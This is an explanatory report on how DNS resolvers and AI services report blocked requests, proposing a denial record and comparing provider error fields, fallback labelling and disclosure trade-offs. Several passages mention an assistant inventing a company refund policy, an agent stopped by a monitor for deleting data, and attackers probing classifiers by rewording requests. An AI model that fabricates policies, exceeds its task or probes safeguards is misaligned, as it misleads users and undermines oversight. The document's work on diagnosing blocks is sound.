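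The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. A program requests an address from a server called a resolver, which may return it, filter the name or fail. The traditional failure code, SERVFAIL, covers many different problems. *Extended DNS Errors* (RFC 8914), an internet standard by Kumari, Hunt and colleagues, describes one harmful result. A resolver that checks digital signatures may reject a forged answer, but the program receives only SERVFAIL and may try the next resolver on its list. If that one does not check signatures, the program accepts the forgery. The standard cites a measurement in which about 11% of clients behaved this way.

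The protection worked, but a vague error led software to bypass it. Vague errors can lead people to do the same. Some people on Azure's forum recommended switching off filters.

The standard adds more specific codes, and those for deliberate denials depend mainly on who imposed the rule. "Blocked" means the resolver's operator imposed it under its own security policy. "Censored" means an outside body required it, for instance through a court order. "Filtered" means the client asked for the filtering. "Prohibited" instead means the client is not authorised to use the server. Technical faults have their own codes, such as "Network Error", "No Reachable Authority" and "Not Ready", which means the server was not fully working when the query arrived.

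AI operators encounter close equivalents of all these: a provider's usage policy, a legal requirement, a filter that the operator switched on, an account without access, and an outage. With separate codes, the customer who sent "Hello" and got OpenAI's catch-all "invalid prompt" error would have known whether to rewrite the prompt, ask about the account, or wait.

A code for the kind of authority behind a block doesn't include a way to contest a mistake. *Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS* (Wing, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding contact details, a written justification, the organisation's name and a number for the specific cause, such as malware or phishing. In its example, a resolver blocks a domain name because of "malware present for 23 days" and supplies a telephone number. If several causes apply, the number identifies the main one and the justification describes them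 all. The draft also adds a code for a block that a resolver passes on from another one upstream. The firm is in the same position as the resolver passing on the block whenever its provider's classifier stops a request.

None of these codes means "this block is a mistake". A resolver whose malware list wrongly includes a harmless site returns the same "Blocked" code for it as for a dangerous one, because it can't detect the error in its list. Most AI guards can't detect such errors either, so the cause of a block often has to be added to the record later.

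### A minimal denial record

Nine fields are enough to cover what these systems record, with a few additions for AI services.

| Field | What it holds | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | A value that links the error to the logs | AWS |
| Outcome | The guard's decision, and what happened to the request | XACML |
| Layer | The guard that stopped the request | AWS's policy type; the proposed DNS code for upstream blocks |
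| Rule and version | The exact rule as it stood at the time | AWS; XACML |
| Owner | The team or company that can change the rule or repair the fault | DNS policy codes |
| Cause class | The cause as far as anyone knows it, and the evidence for it | XACML status codes; DNS codes |
| Scope and duration | How much the block covers and when it ends | Limits on how long DNS answers stay in a cache |
| Retry | Whether trying again can help, and under what condition | XACML's code for missing information |
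| Appeal | Where to contest the block | The proposed DNS contact field |

In the firm's case, suppose that the customer with the leaking drain cleaner bought a whole carton and the assistant tries to refund €140. A rule stops refunds above €100 unless a person approves them. The guard writes this record:

```json
{
  "request_id": "r-48213",
  "outcome": { "decision": "deny", "action": "blocked" },
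  "layer": "tool_permission_policy",
  "rule": { "id": "refund-limit", "version": 7 },
  "owner": "payments_team",
  "cause": { "class": "policy_applied", "basis": "rule_match" },
  "scope": { "covers": "this_refund", "ends": "on_approval" },
  "retry": "after_approval",
  "appeal": "payments_approval_queue"
}
```

The outcome has two parts, a decision and an action, so that a failed check stays visible. When the decision is "indeterminate", the action shows whether the guard failed closed ("blocked") or failed open ("allowed"). A fallback would need a third action.

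The cause class is a reason code, a fixed value that software can read. An alert that counts "malfunction" codes will still work if the wording of the messages changes. Before its 2021 change, AWS told customers whose systems depended on the exact wording of its errors to rely on error codes instead. Wing and colleagues go further and forbid programs to use the written justification to enforce security policy.

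The firm should record the exact version of the rule. XACML does this in its list of applicable policies and doesn't allow a reference to the "latest" version there, since the latest version may have changed by the time anyone looks.

The record should also state the block's scope and duration to prevent confusion about them. A block may stop one refund, or it may affect a conversation for an hour, as Anthropic's fallback can, or a whole organisation, as OpenAI's suspensions can. Old results may persist after somebody corrects the rule, so the record should include any delay before the correction takes effect. For filtered DNS answers, Wing and colleagues suggest an expiry time of 10 seconds, or 30 to 60 seconds where rules change less often.

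A request identifier helps explain a denial only if the log it leads to records the reason. In Classmethod's test, even the bare "Access Denied" came with an identifier, but S3's ordinary access log keeps the identifier and an error code without the reason. A separate log, CloudTrail, keeps the full message, but only if the customer has already turned on recording of individual file operations, which costs extra. The firm should save the denial record when the block happens, because it may not be able to reconstruct the reason later.

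The record also leaves out the customer's message. Kumari and colleagues warn against putting private information in error text, and authorised staff can use the identifier to find the message if they need it.

### One refund with four causes

The record above describes a policy applied as intended. The same customer could fail to get the same refund for three other reasons.

If a customer writes that a cleaner burned through its box, the firm's own filter may wrongly block the message as a request about dangerous chemicals. The filter can record its category, version and score, but not that the block was a mistake, so the cause stays "undetermined" until someone reads the message.

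A misconfiguration can produce exactly the record shown above. Suppose the payments team had raised the limit to €200 in version 8, but nobody deployed it, so the guard still applied version 7. Someone would find the fault only by comparing the record's version number with the firm's list of approved rules.

If the order database times out before the guard can compare the amount with the limit, the denial results from a malfunction. The guard detects the timeout directly, so it can record the correct cause immediately.

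The table shows each record after review, with the cause that the guard first entered on a separate line.

| Field | Policy applied | False block | Misconfiguration | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Deny | Deny | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Layer | Tool permission policy | Firm's own filter | Tool permission policy | Tool permission policy |
| Rule and version | Refund limit, 7 | Dangerous chemicals, 12 | Refund limit, 7 (8 approved) | Refund limit, 7 (not evaluated) |
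| Owner | Payments team | Filter team | Payments team | Database team |
| Cause entered first | Policy applied | Undetermined | Policy applied | Malfunction |
| Cause after review | Policy applied | False block | Misconfiguration | Malfunction |
| Scope and duration | This refund, until approval | Similar complaints, until the filter changes | Refunds above €100 and up to €200, until version 8 is live | All refunds, until the database recovers |
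| Retry | After approval | After the filter changes | After version 8 is live | After a minute, then at longer intervals |
| Appeal | Payments approval queue | Filter review queue | Payments team | Database team's fault line |

Reviewers can recognise only the malfunction from the first record alone. To find the other two faults, they have to compare the record with something else, such as the policy's purpose or the list of approved versions. The firm should therefore let reviewers correct the recorded cause while keeping the original entry. If it overwrites that entry, it loses the evidence of how often its guards' first explanations are wrong.

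### Scores and generated explanations

A named rule is strong evidence because anyone can check it. The refund was €140, version 7 set the limit at €100, and repeating the comparison will give the same result. This establishes why this guard acted, but not that the rule was right or that no other rule would have stopped the refund.

A classifier score of 0.91 for dangerous chemicals shows how strongly the classifier associated the message with that category. It does not identify which words caused the block, and it may not mean that the block has a 91% chance of being correct. That chance depends partly on how rare real violations are. Suppose 20 of the firm's 10,000 daily requests seek something dangerous, and the filter catches 18 of them. If it also wrongly blocks one in 200 of the other 9,980, that adds about 50 false blocks, so roughly three quarters of its blocks (50 out of 68) would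 be mistakes.

For a classifier's block, the record should give the score as the basis and leave the cause undetermined. It should also include the classifier's version, the category and the threshold in force. Comparing the score with the threshold shows whether the case was borderline, and recording the threshold can also reveal an accidental change to the setting.

A generated explanation is even weaker evidence. If an operator asks a model why a guard blocked a message, the model will usually give a plausible answer. But it may be working only from the message and a description of the policy, and its answer need not match the calculation that caused the block. The explanation can suggest where a reviewer might look first. The record should keep it in a separate text field, marked as generated, and no program should use it to set the cause class.

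The same caution applies when the model itself refuses. No guard has acted, so the firm's software has to write the record, listing "model" as the layer and naming no rule. If the assistant tells the customer that company policy forbids refunds on chemicals, the firm should first check whether it has such a policy.

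## What AI services report when they block

The invented firm can design the denial record for its own filter and refund rule, but when its provider's classifier blocks a request, the firm has only the fields the provider sends back. Those fields differ widely between services, and Anthropic's changed several times within a year.

### Errors and successes

Every web response has an HTTP status code. A code in the 200s means success, one in the 400s means something was wrong with the request, and one in the 500s means the server failed. Operators commonly calculate an error rate from these codes and watch it on a dashboard.

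When Anthropic blocks a request, it sends a successful response (status 200) with the `stop_reason` field set to "refusal". An AWS example shows the same fields for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several companies. Microsoft says Azure returns a 400 error for a blocked prompt, but returns 200 with `finish_reason` set to "content_filter" for a blocked reply. If the operator asks for several alternative replies at once, one successful response can contain both a complete reply and a filtered one.

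Google reports blocks on its Gemini models in two formats. In the newer one, described in Google's *Safety settings*, blocking either the prompt or the reply produces a 400 error. The older one, which Google's *Safety and content filters* documents for its business cloud, is an ordinary response that includes the reason for the block. OpenAI returns errors, with the code `cyber_policy` for suspected hacking. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a separate system watches agents for actions their users may not have wanted, and stops them with status 403 and the code `misalignment_policy_violation`.

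| Service | HTTP status | Field with the reason | Categories | Names the exact rule? | Labels a fallback? | Separates a malfunction from a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 200 | `stop_reason`, `stop_details` | Cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, reasoning extraction, general harms, or none | No, only the policy area | Yes, if the operator has set one up | Mostly: outages return errors |
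| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | As for Anthropic | As for Anthropic | AWS's example shows cybersecurity | No | Only if the operator's retry software adds a label | Mostly |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | An error, status unspecified | `code` | Cybersecurity | No | No fallback described | Mostly, apart from the catch-all "invalid prompt" error |
| OpenAI, agent monitoring | 403 | `code`, plus a separate alert | Data transfer, data access, destructive activity, other | No | No fallback described | Mostly |
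| Azure | 400 for a prompt, 200 for a reply | `code` or `finish_reason` | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, and optional checks such as attack detection | No, only the category | No fallback described | Mostly: a note appears if the filter did not run |
| Gemini, newer format | 400 | `code` | Safety, jailbreak, prohibited content, blocklist | No | No fallback described | Mostly: each of these codes means a block |
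| Gemini, older format | 200 | `blockReason`, `finishReason`, `safetyRatings` | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content, and some fixed filters | No, but it gives scores | No fallback described | Not if the reason is "OTHER" or unspecified |

The Bedrock row covers only Claude's own classifiers. AWS also sells configurable filters, called Guardrails, which have a format of their own.

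Unlike the refund record, none of these responses includes a rule identifier and version. In Google's older format, the model version is a partial substitute. It also identifies the version of the adjustable filters, because Google doesn't update those filters after it releases the model. If the same prompt starts to fail on the same Gemini model, the operator can check for a changed setting or input before suspecting a new filter.

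### What an error dashboard misses

Suppose the provider's classifier accounts for 60 of the firm's 110 daily blocks, 40 on customers' messages and 20 on the model's replies. An error dashboard would count all 60 with Gemini's newer format, 40 with Azure, and none with Anthropic's API or Gemini's older format. If the firm moved from Gemini's older format to the newer one, its error rate would rise by 0.6 percentage points even if the filters behaved as before.

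The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a programmer adds a field to the order-lookup tool requiring the model to write out its reasoning, and Anthropic's classifier against reasoning extraction starts blocking 1,500 requests a day. The dashboard still shows the usual 20 server errors, or 0.2%. Average response time might even improve, because an empty reply is quick to send. The firm would probably learn about the problem from its customers.

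A dashboard that counts only status codes in the 500s would miss Azure's and Google's blocks too. Any dashboard based on status codes can also miss blocks in streamed replies, because the server sends the code before the reply starts. OpenAI warns that a `cyber_policy` error can arrive mid-stream, when the dashboard may already have recorded a success.

Operators can also easily misread the results of a batch, a set of requests submitted to run together. If the firm sent Anthropic 2,000 product reviews to summarise overnight and the classifier blocked 30, all 2,000 could come back marked "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents, a blocked turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", the usual value for a finished reply, so an unfinished task could look complete. Anthropic therefore tells operators to check two fields and treat the turn as blocked if either contains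 "refusal".

The operator should count the "refusal" marker itself, separately from errors, rather than count empty replies. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that Claude sometimes returns nothing because it treats its turn as complete, typically after a tool has returned a result. No classifier has acted in that case, and the fix is to change how the program arranges its messages. Counting empty replies would also miss blocked replies that contain text because the classifier stopped them partway.

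### How much of the reason arrives

In September 2025, developers whose requests set off one of Anthropic's classifiers received a "refusal" marker and whatever text the model had already produced. Anthropic told them that "No additional refusal message is included" and left them to write their own message for users.

By June 2026 the response also contained `stop_details`, with a category and a short explanation. Anthropic then listed four categories and later added a fifth, "general harms", for parts of its usage policy that the other four don't cover. As with AWS's access errors, software should rely on the category and not on the wording. For a cybersecurity block, Anthropic's example includes the phrase "could enable cyber harm", while AWS's includes "restrictions on violative cyber content", so a program that searched for one phrase would miss the other.

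Some blocks have no category, and Anthropic describes the empty value as normal and permanent, so the operator can't expect a reason to appear later. The model's own refusals are even harder to count. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published on the model's release day, says that these refusals also carry the "refusal" marker, but Anthropic's current documentation says that they arrive as ordinary text. An operator should follow the current documentation, but an empty category alone doesn't rule out a refusal by the model.

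Microsoft's descriptions of Azure are also inconsistent. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* says the error indicates which category triggered the filter, for both prompts and replies. But the example error in its overview has no category, only the code "content_filter" and the message "The response was filtered". Another field in the error shows that the filter actually stopped the prompt, so a programmer who relied on the message would start by looking at the reply instead.

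Azure can also report on content that it allows. Its annotations give the severity of each category and label harmless text "safe". Ratings on allowed requests can show that a filter has changed, as they did for the customer whose requests for news about Yemen suddenly went through with a low rating. But according to Microsoft's overview, a response contains no moderation details if all its replies pass, so operators should check what their own deployment returns before they build a monitor on these ratings.

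Google's older format gives the most detail. In one example, Google scores a reply 0.95 ("high") for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 ("medium") for its severity. A `blocked` field marks this category as the cause, and the response also includes scores for the other three categories. The stop reason shows whether the operator can adjust the filter. "SAFETY" means an adjustable filter blocked the reply, while "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" means a fixed one did, usually because of child sexual abuse material.

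A firm comparing providers can confuse the two kinds of score. On Azure, "high" means the content is severe, while in the Gemini API's adjustable filters it means the content is likely to be harmful, however mild the harm. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although most people would consider the second sentence more severe. Google's business cloud uses both measures by default, so the same threshold can block different content there than in the Gemini API.

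Google's newer format leaves the detail out again. Its example error contains the code "safety" and a request to modify the input, but no score or harm category. The code also doesn't distinguish a blocked prompt from a blocked reply. Someone testing by hand in AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers, can still see the category and probability, but a program that receives only the example's fields doesn't get them.

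The operator's own software can remove more information or rename it. The UK's AI Security Institute says its testing tool, Inspect, records a Claude block as "content_filter", which is also Azure's name for its blocks. Inspect keeps the original category in Anthropic's `stop_details`, but if a tool kept only "content_filter", operators couldn't tell the two kinds of block apart.

### How a fallback is labelled

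Bricken and colleagues point out that operators can't turn fallback on for a whole Anthropic account, so they have to request it each time. In the simplest set-up, the operator sets the `fallbacks` field to "default" and Anthropic chooses a substitute model suited to the category of the block. An operator that has tested particular models can instead list up to three, and the API tries them in order.

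If Fable 5 blocks a request and Opus 4.8 answers it, the response names Opus 4.8 as the model. A label inside the reply records which model stopped, which one continued and the category of the block. Anthropic added the category after June so that a fallback no longer hides the reason for the block. The usage record `usage.iterations` lists every attempt by every model.

Counting only labels undercounts fallbacks, because later replies in the conversation that come straight from the substitute have no label. If a customer sends ten more messages while this routing lasts, the substitute may write 11 replies, but only the first will be labeled. The usage record covers all 11.

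Streaming can also cause a program to record the wrong model. If the classifier stops Fable partway through a reply, the stream has already listed Fable as the model, and Opus continues from the partial text. A program that saves the model's name when the stream opens will attribute the whole answer to Fable. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. A firm that used them to compare models could judge Fable by answers that Opus wrote.

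Operators can easily leave some requests without fallback. A retry button may build its own request and omit the setting, as may a background task. The setting also doesn't carry over to a subagent, a second agent that the main one starts for part of a job. One blocked question could therefore get an answer on the first attempt and a bare block after the user presses "retry". A refused request's details can help to locate the problem:

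| What the block contains | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No `recommended_model` field | The request did not ask for fallback. |
| A model's name in `recommended_model` | The substitute was overloaded or had reached its rate limit. |
| A `fallback_message` entry in the usage record | The substitute ran and blocked the request too. |
| An empty `recommended_model` and no `fallback_message` entry | Anthropic recommends no substitute for this category. |

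Each problem needs a different fix. The first row shows a programming mistake and the second shows a capacity shortage, but a monitor that reads only "refusal" would classify both as ordinary policy blocks.

Anthropic's automatic server-side fallback isn't available for Haiku 5.5 or for batches. Operators using Haiku 5.5 need their own retry software. A batch item that requests fallback returns an error and counts as a failure, even though a blocked item counts as a success.

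OpenAI describes a different arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. During an extra safety check, a user may see an option to retry with a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says this option will not switch models silently, so the user makes the choice.

### Blocks that go beyond one request

A user can get OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error because of someone else's behaviour. For most customers, the error means that suspicious activity has passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to the model. Suppose a security company gives 500 analysts access through one account. If one analyst's requests pass the threshold, a colleague who then asks for a summary of a meeting gets `cyber_policy`. The classifier may not have flagged the colleague's request, even though the block looks like a classifier mistake.

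Customers with zero data retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI does not keep the content of their requests, can get the same code for a single suspicious request as well as for a wider suspension. The code alone does not distinguish the two. Sending an unrelated, harmless request might help, since it should succeed if only the earlier request triggered the code.

An operator can send OpenAI a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, with every request. OpenAI may then suspend only the user responsible for a violation, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and suggests making them by scrambling a username or email address so that OpenAI receives no personal details.

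A firm can misconfigure the identifiers in a few ways. They do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a firm that identifies customers in text chats must do so again for images and live sessions. OpenAI's sample code uses the identifier "user_123456". If a programmer copied it unchanged, OpenAI would see all the firm's customers as one person. OpenAI can block an identifier from its models for a high-confidence violation in its biology and chemistry checks, and it says it cannot currently unblock one. If one customer's requests got the shared identifier blocked, every customer would get an `identifier blocked` error.

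OpenAI also provides records of its enforcement notices. OpenAI's *Safety* describes a record that includes the affected identifier and shows whether the notice is a warning or a deactivation. The reason can be empty, but the record is still more useful than the error alone because the operator can see who was affected and whether access has already ended.

Some OpenAI checks delay a response before they block anything. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. If the check passes, the reply continues. Earlier wording told some users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which sounded much more like an accusation.

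If an account sent enough risky requests to GPT-5.6, it could trigger extra checks on all of its requests, including those unrelated to security or biology. Codex users would see a notice, but for the API, OpenAI said only that responses might take longer. An API operator could easily mistake a delay caused by these checks for an overloaded server. If the check fails during a streamed request, no text arrives, which could look like a timeout and trigger retries that add to the risky traffic.

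### When OpenAI stops an agent

Blocks from OpenAI's agent monitoring are particularly easy to misread. The monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions after they happen, so it can stop a conversation after the agent has deleted a file or sent data. Suppose the firm asks an agent to remove duplicate orders, and the monitor stops it after 300 deletions. OpenAI returns a 403 error whose type is `invalid_request_error`. An operator could take this to mean that the request was badly formed, although the block is about what the agent did.

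A programmer might look up the 403 status in OpenAI's *Error codes*. As of August 2026, this general list didn't include `cyber_policy` or `misalignment_policy_violation`, and its only numbered entry for 403 covered requests from unsupported countries. The programmer could spend time checking where the requests came from while the 300 deleted orders went unchecked.

The firm can subscribe to alerts that give the type of concern and the identifiers of the request and response. If the `request_paused` field is true, that confirms only that OpenAI registered a block. The firm still has to check its own order records to find out whether the agent stopped and whether anyone reversed its actions.

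The flag is also weak evidence that the agent made a mistake. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that the agent's actions merit review but may have been correct. In the API, the operator cannot resume a stopped conversation even after finding that the agent did exactly what the user wanted. Some requests produce alerts without an automatic stop, and OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface has no such monitoring.

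### Separating the four causes

No service's response lets an operator distinguish between an intended policy, a false block, a misconfiguration and a malfunction in every case. Malfunctions that stop the service altogether are the easiest to recognise. OpenAI, for example, uses status codes 429 for exceeded limits and 500 or 503 for faults and overload, which an operator can usually tell apart from blocks.

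If a faulty update made a classifier flag every greeting, the operator would receive the same category or code as for a real violation. Google's older format can also give the reason for a block as "OTHER". Google places a note about unsupported languages beside this reason, which suggests that a harmless question in an unsupported language could produce it. An operator that saw only "OTHER" would not know whether to translate the question, report a fault or warn the user.

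Google's older format is the best of these for finding misconfigurations. If the firm believes it has set the dangerous-content filter to block only high scores, but a block arrives with both scores at medium, the filter cannot be using that setting. Azure allows a similar comparison if the response includes the severity. In Gemini's newer format, the firm can reason only from the defaults. The adjustable filters are off unless someone turns them on, so a "safety" block in a project that never enabled them deserves investigation. Even this comparison requires care, because Google's documentation for its business cloud lists the default as "off" in one place and medium in another.

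Anthropic gives operators no threshold to set, so their most likely settings mistakes involve fallback, and the fields in the table above can expose those. OpenAI's responses are less helpful for finding settings mistakes. Its Daybreak programme gives approved security teams looser safeguards, but according to OpenAI, a request to GPT-6.1 Terra that leaves out one setting gets the standard safeguards. OpenAI also says in its troubleshooting advice that a project can be ineligible because of its default status and that access changes can take 15 minutes to apply. An approved customer could presumably get a cybersecurity block for any of these reasons and conclude that its approval did not cover the work.

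False blocks are the hardest to identify from a response, and Anthropic warns that legitimate work can trigger four of its five categories. Scores help somewhat. In another of Google's examples, the filter blocks a reply for harassment with a probability of 0.72, rated medium. A reviewer might check that block before one scored 0.95, though either could be a mistake.

Judged by the information in the response, Google's older format is the most useful for diagnosing a filter, and Anthropic's is the clearest about fallback. Azure's is nearly as useful as Google's older format if the deployment returns categories and severities. Google's newer format and OpenAI's errors give the operator the least information, and OpenAI's are harder still to work with because a block may apply to an entire account.

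When a customer contests a block that seems wrong, OpenAI asks them to supply much of the missing record: the exact message, the model, the time and time zone, a short description of the task, and the request identifier if there is one. An operator that displayed an apology and saved none of these details would have little to send.

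## How much of the reason to disclose, and to whom

Providers leave some gaps in their responses deliberately. A developer that explains every block also informs the people its safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic gave this reason in June 2026 for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards. Operators face a smaller version of the same choice when they decide what to tell a customer.

### The case for withholding

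For example, if the invented firm's assistant tells customers about the €100 refund limit, someone who wants €140 can ask for €70 twice. The firm could prevent this by applying the limit to each customer's total refunds in a month, but that would also stop an honest customer who had received two broken items. The original per-refund limit might have worked well enough if customers had never learned about it.

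Anthropic reasoned similarly about its classifiers. Someone who sees that a request has been blocked can reword it and try again, learning a little each time about what the classifier catches. To withstand this, the classifier has to block requests that merely resemble the prohibited ones, including some that are harmless. A hidden safeguard doesn't reveal when it has been triggered, so it can be narrower. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb, reproduces the full announcement, in which Anthropic said that making the safeguards visible "makes them easier to work around".

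The mechanism is plausible, and the safeguards that were visible from the start did draw complaints. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman. But Anthropic's announcement included no false positive rate for either version of the hidden safeguard, so it is hard to say how much secrecy improved accuracy.

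Operators might prefer a visible safeguard even if a hidden one is much more accurate. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 3 of a firm's 10,000 daily requests, while a visible one wrongly blocks 30. The visible safeguard makes ten times as many mistakes, so the firm should prefer it only if a hidden mistake does more than ten times as much harm as a visible one. If a programmer needs five minutes to deal with each visible block and spends an hour rewriting prompts after each weakened answer, the firm loses 150 minutes a day with the visible safeguard and 180 with the hidden one.

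Slightly different numbers would favor the hidden safeguard, but the comparison makes it look better than it is, because the firm would probably never notice most of the weakened answers and would use them. Users can also report visible mistakes. In its announcement, Anthropic offered a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for API requests, and said that reports help it tune the classifiers. The 30 false blocks should therefore become fewer over time, but the firm could do nothing to reduce the 3 hidden ones and would also have reason to doubt the other 9,997 answers.

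Secrecy harms the developer too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Goldman, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Interconnects found the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to impose them. It criticised the hidden filter most strongly.

The secrecy was also oddly targeted. Anthropic had described the safeguard in its system card, and frontier model developers were presumably the people most likely to search the card for restrictions on their work. They would have known to look for weakened answers, while an ordinary programmer who strayed into the subject would not have.

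A provider has other defences against probing. Someone who tries dozens of wordings triggers dozens of blocks, so the provider can count them and restrict the account, as OpenAI does. A determined attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, and a suspension can affect innocent colleagues, but this defence still lets the provider reveal each block without giving everyone unlimited attempts.

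### Blocks, categories and thresholds

A developer can disclose that a block happened, which category of rule applied, or where the threshold lies. Anthropic's original design withheld all three from the user, but the case for secrecy is much stronger for some of them than for others.

Operators need to know that a block happened before they can retry, appeal, use another model or count how often blocks happen. Disclosing a block also helps attackers by showing them whether each attempt worked, and Anthropic's argument is mainly about this signal. But withholding it harms operators so much that a developer would need strong evidence to justify doing so.

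From the category, an operator can tell which policy to read, whether its own system prompt might be responsible, and whether a verification programme could help. An attacker usually learns less, since someone who asked for help with a cyberattack already knows that the request concerned cybersecurity. The category reveals more when a request touches several subjects, because it shows which classifier the request triggered.

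Scores and thresholds are the parts of a reason most useful to an attacker. An attacker who is told only that 20 attempts failed can't tell whether the twentieth came any closer, but could if each attempt returned a score. An operator needs these numbers to find a wrong setting, but only if it controls that setting. Azure's customers choose the severity threshold for their filters, so hiding it from their administrators would protect nothing. Anthropic's customers can't adjust its classifiers, and could do little with a score except compare borderline cases.

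Unlike most thresholds, the refund limit can be disclosed. A customer with a genuine €140 claim benefits from knowing that larger refunds need approval, and the firm can add up each customer's claims so that splitting them doesn't evade the limit. A rule doesn't need to be secret if it still works when everyone knows it. Classifiers rarely meet that standard, because there are far more ways to reword a request than to split a claim.

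### What Reddit users did after an explanation

Content moderators had to decide how much of their reasons to disclose, and to whom, long before AI assistants were common, and researchers have studied what people do after receiving an explanation. Much of the evidence comes from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers moderate communities called subreddits and remove posts that break local rules.

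In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why the post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied behaviour instead of opinions. In a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, they used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they tend to share, to identify the kinds of explanation moderators gave. They then used regression models to relate those explanations to each user's later posts and removals. Users who had received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from human moderators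 had no significant advantage over those from bots.

This suggests that a standard reason attached by software can provide much of the benefit of an explanation, which is encouraging for operators. In an interview for Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver questioned whether it was fair to expect volunteers to do the extra work of explaining removals. A guard can add a reason code with almost no extra work.

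But the study doesn't prove that the explanations caused the improvement, because nobody assigned them at random. Moderators may be more willing to explain a removal to a newcomer who got the format wrong than to a spammer, and the newcomer would probably have improved anyway. Subreddits that explain their removals may also have clearer rules. Regression can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured.

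Anyone who uses this evidence against Anthropic's argument also has to explain why users have fewer posts removed. They may have accepted the rule, or they may have learned how to evade it. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research on explanations left this open. The difference matters a great deal for a classifier that screens for help with weapons, but hardly at all for a subreddit's formatting rules, since a user who evades the filter by using the correct format has complied.

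Zhou and colleagues examined about 11.8 million moderation messages, 86% of them sent by bots, to 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. They estimated the probability that each user complied, which they defined as neither sharply reducing their posts nor having an unusually high share removed afterwards. Average compliance was 0.88 after formatting violations and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content. It was higher when the message came from a bot than when it came from an individual moderator or a shared team account.

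The effect of an explanation seemed to depend on the violation. Reasoned explanations were associated with less repeat rule-breaking when the problem was formatting. When the content was harmful or illegal, longer messages were associated with more repeat rule-breaking, nearly five times as strongly as for account problems such as being too new to post. The researchers concluded that reasons help when a rule is clear and the user can correct the violation.

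These results are suggestive at best. The study was observational, most users had no further removals, and only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and context tested remained significant after statistical correction. Every message contained some explanation, so the study can't show whether giving one is better than giving none. A user who had learned to evade the moderators would also count as compliant.

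Still, the distinction is a sensible guide for AI services. If a system prompt sets off a classifier by asking the model to write out its reasoning, a detailed explanation is worth giving because the operator can then fix the problem in minutes. Someone who has asked for a dangerous synthesis route doesn't need such an explanation.

Explanations can also teach people who have broken no rule. According to Warrington College of Business, a study of about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits found that users broke fewer rules after a removal, especially when they received explanations or guidelines. People also seemed to learn from seeing others' posts removed. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) compared similar users of two large subreddits and found that those who had seen removal explanations later posted more. An AI block usually happens in private, so an operator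 gets this benefit only if it publishes its rules or circulates examples among its staff.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to hosting services, such as social networks, which store information that users provide. If a service restricts content because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, it must give the affected user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The duty applies to removing or demoting posts, stopping payments and suspending accounts.

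The statement must include at least:

- the type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers;
- the facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed a report or the service's own investigation;
- any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term that the service relied on, and why the content breaks it;
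- the ways to contest the decision.

Article 17 requires nearly the same information as the denial record for the refund: the action taken, the rule, the scope, the cause and the appeal. It also requires an explanation of how the rule applies to the facts. It doesn't list a classifier's score or threshold, but the information must be as precise as reasonably possible and sufficient for the user to contest the decision effectively, so a notice with only "you broke our rules" is not enough.

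A service need not send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material, or if the service is carrying out certain orders from public authorities. The exception for commercial material comes closest to the probing argument, because spammers send messages in bulk and can adapt quickly. The law contains no general exception for a platform that thinks secrecy would make its filters work better.

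In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X, formerly Twitter, had breached Article 17 by failing to give a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, an adequate statement of reasons for restricting his account. The court also found that X had failed to provide an effective point of contact. Mekić had shared criticism of a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. X's automated systems associated the post with such material, and X made his account harder to find through search. This is one judgment from a lower court, but it is a good example of a block that was both silent and mistaken. Mekić was able to challenge it only because he noticed that his account had become less visible.

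A user may learn nothing from a statement. Online platforms above a certain size must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public EU database. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. It found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure and that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies in X's records. The categories can be vague even when a platform uses them correctly. "Scope of platform service", for example, can cover an age restriction or a language requirement.

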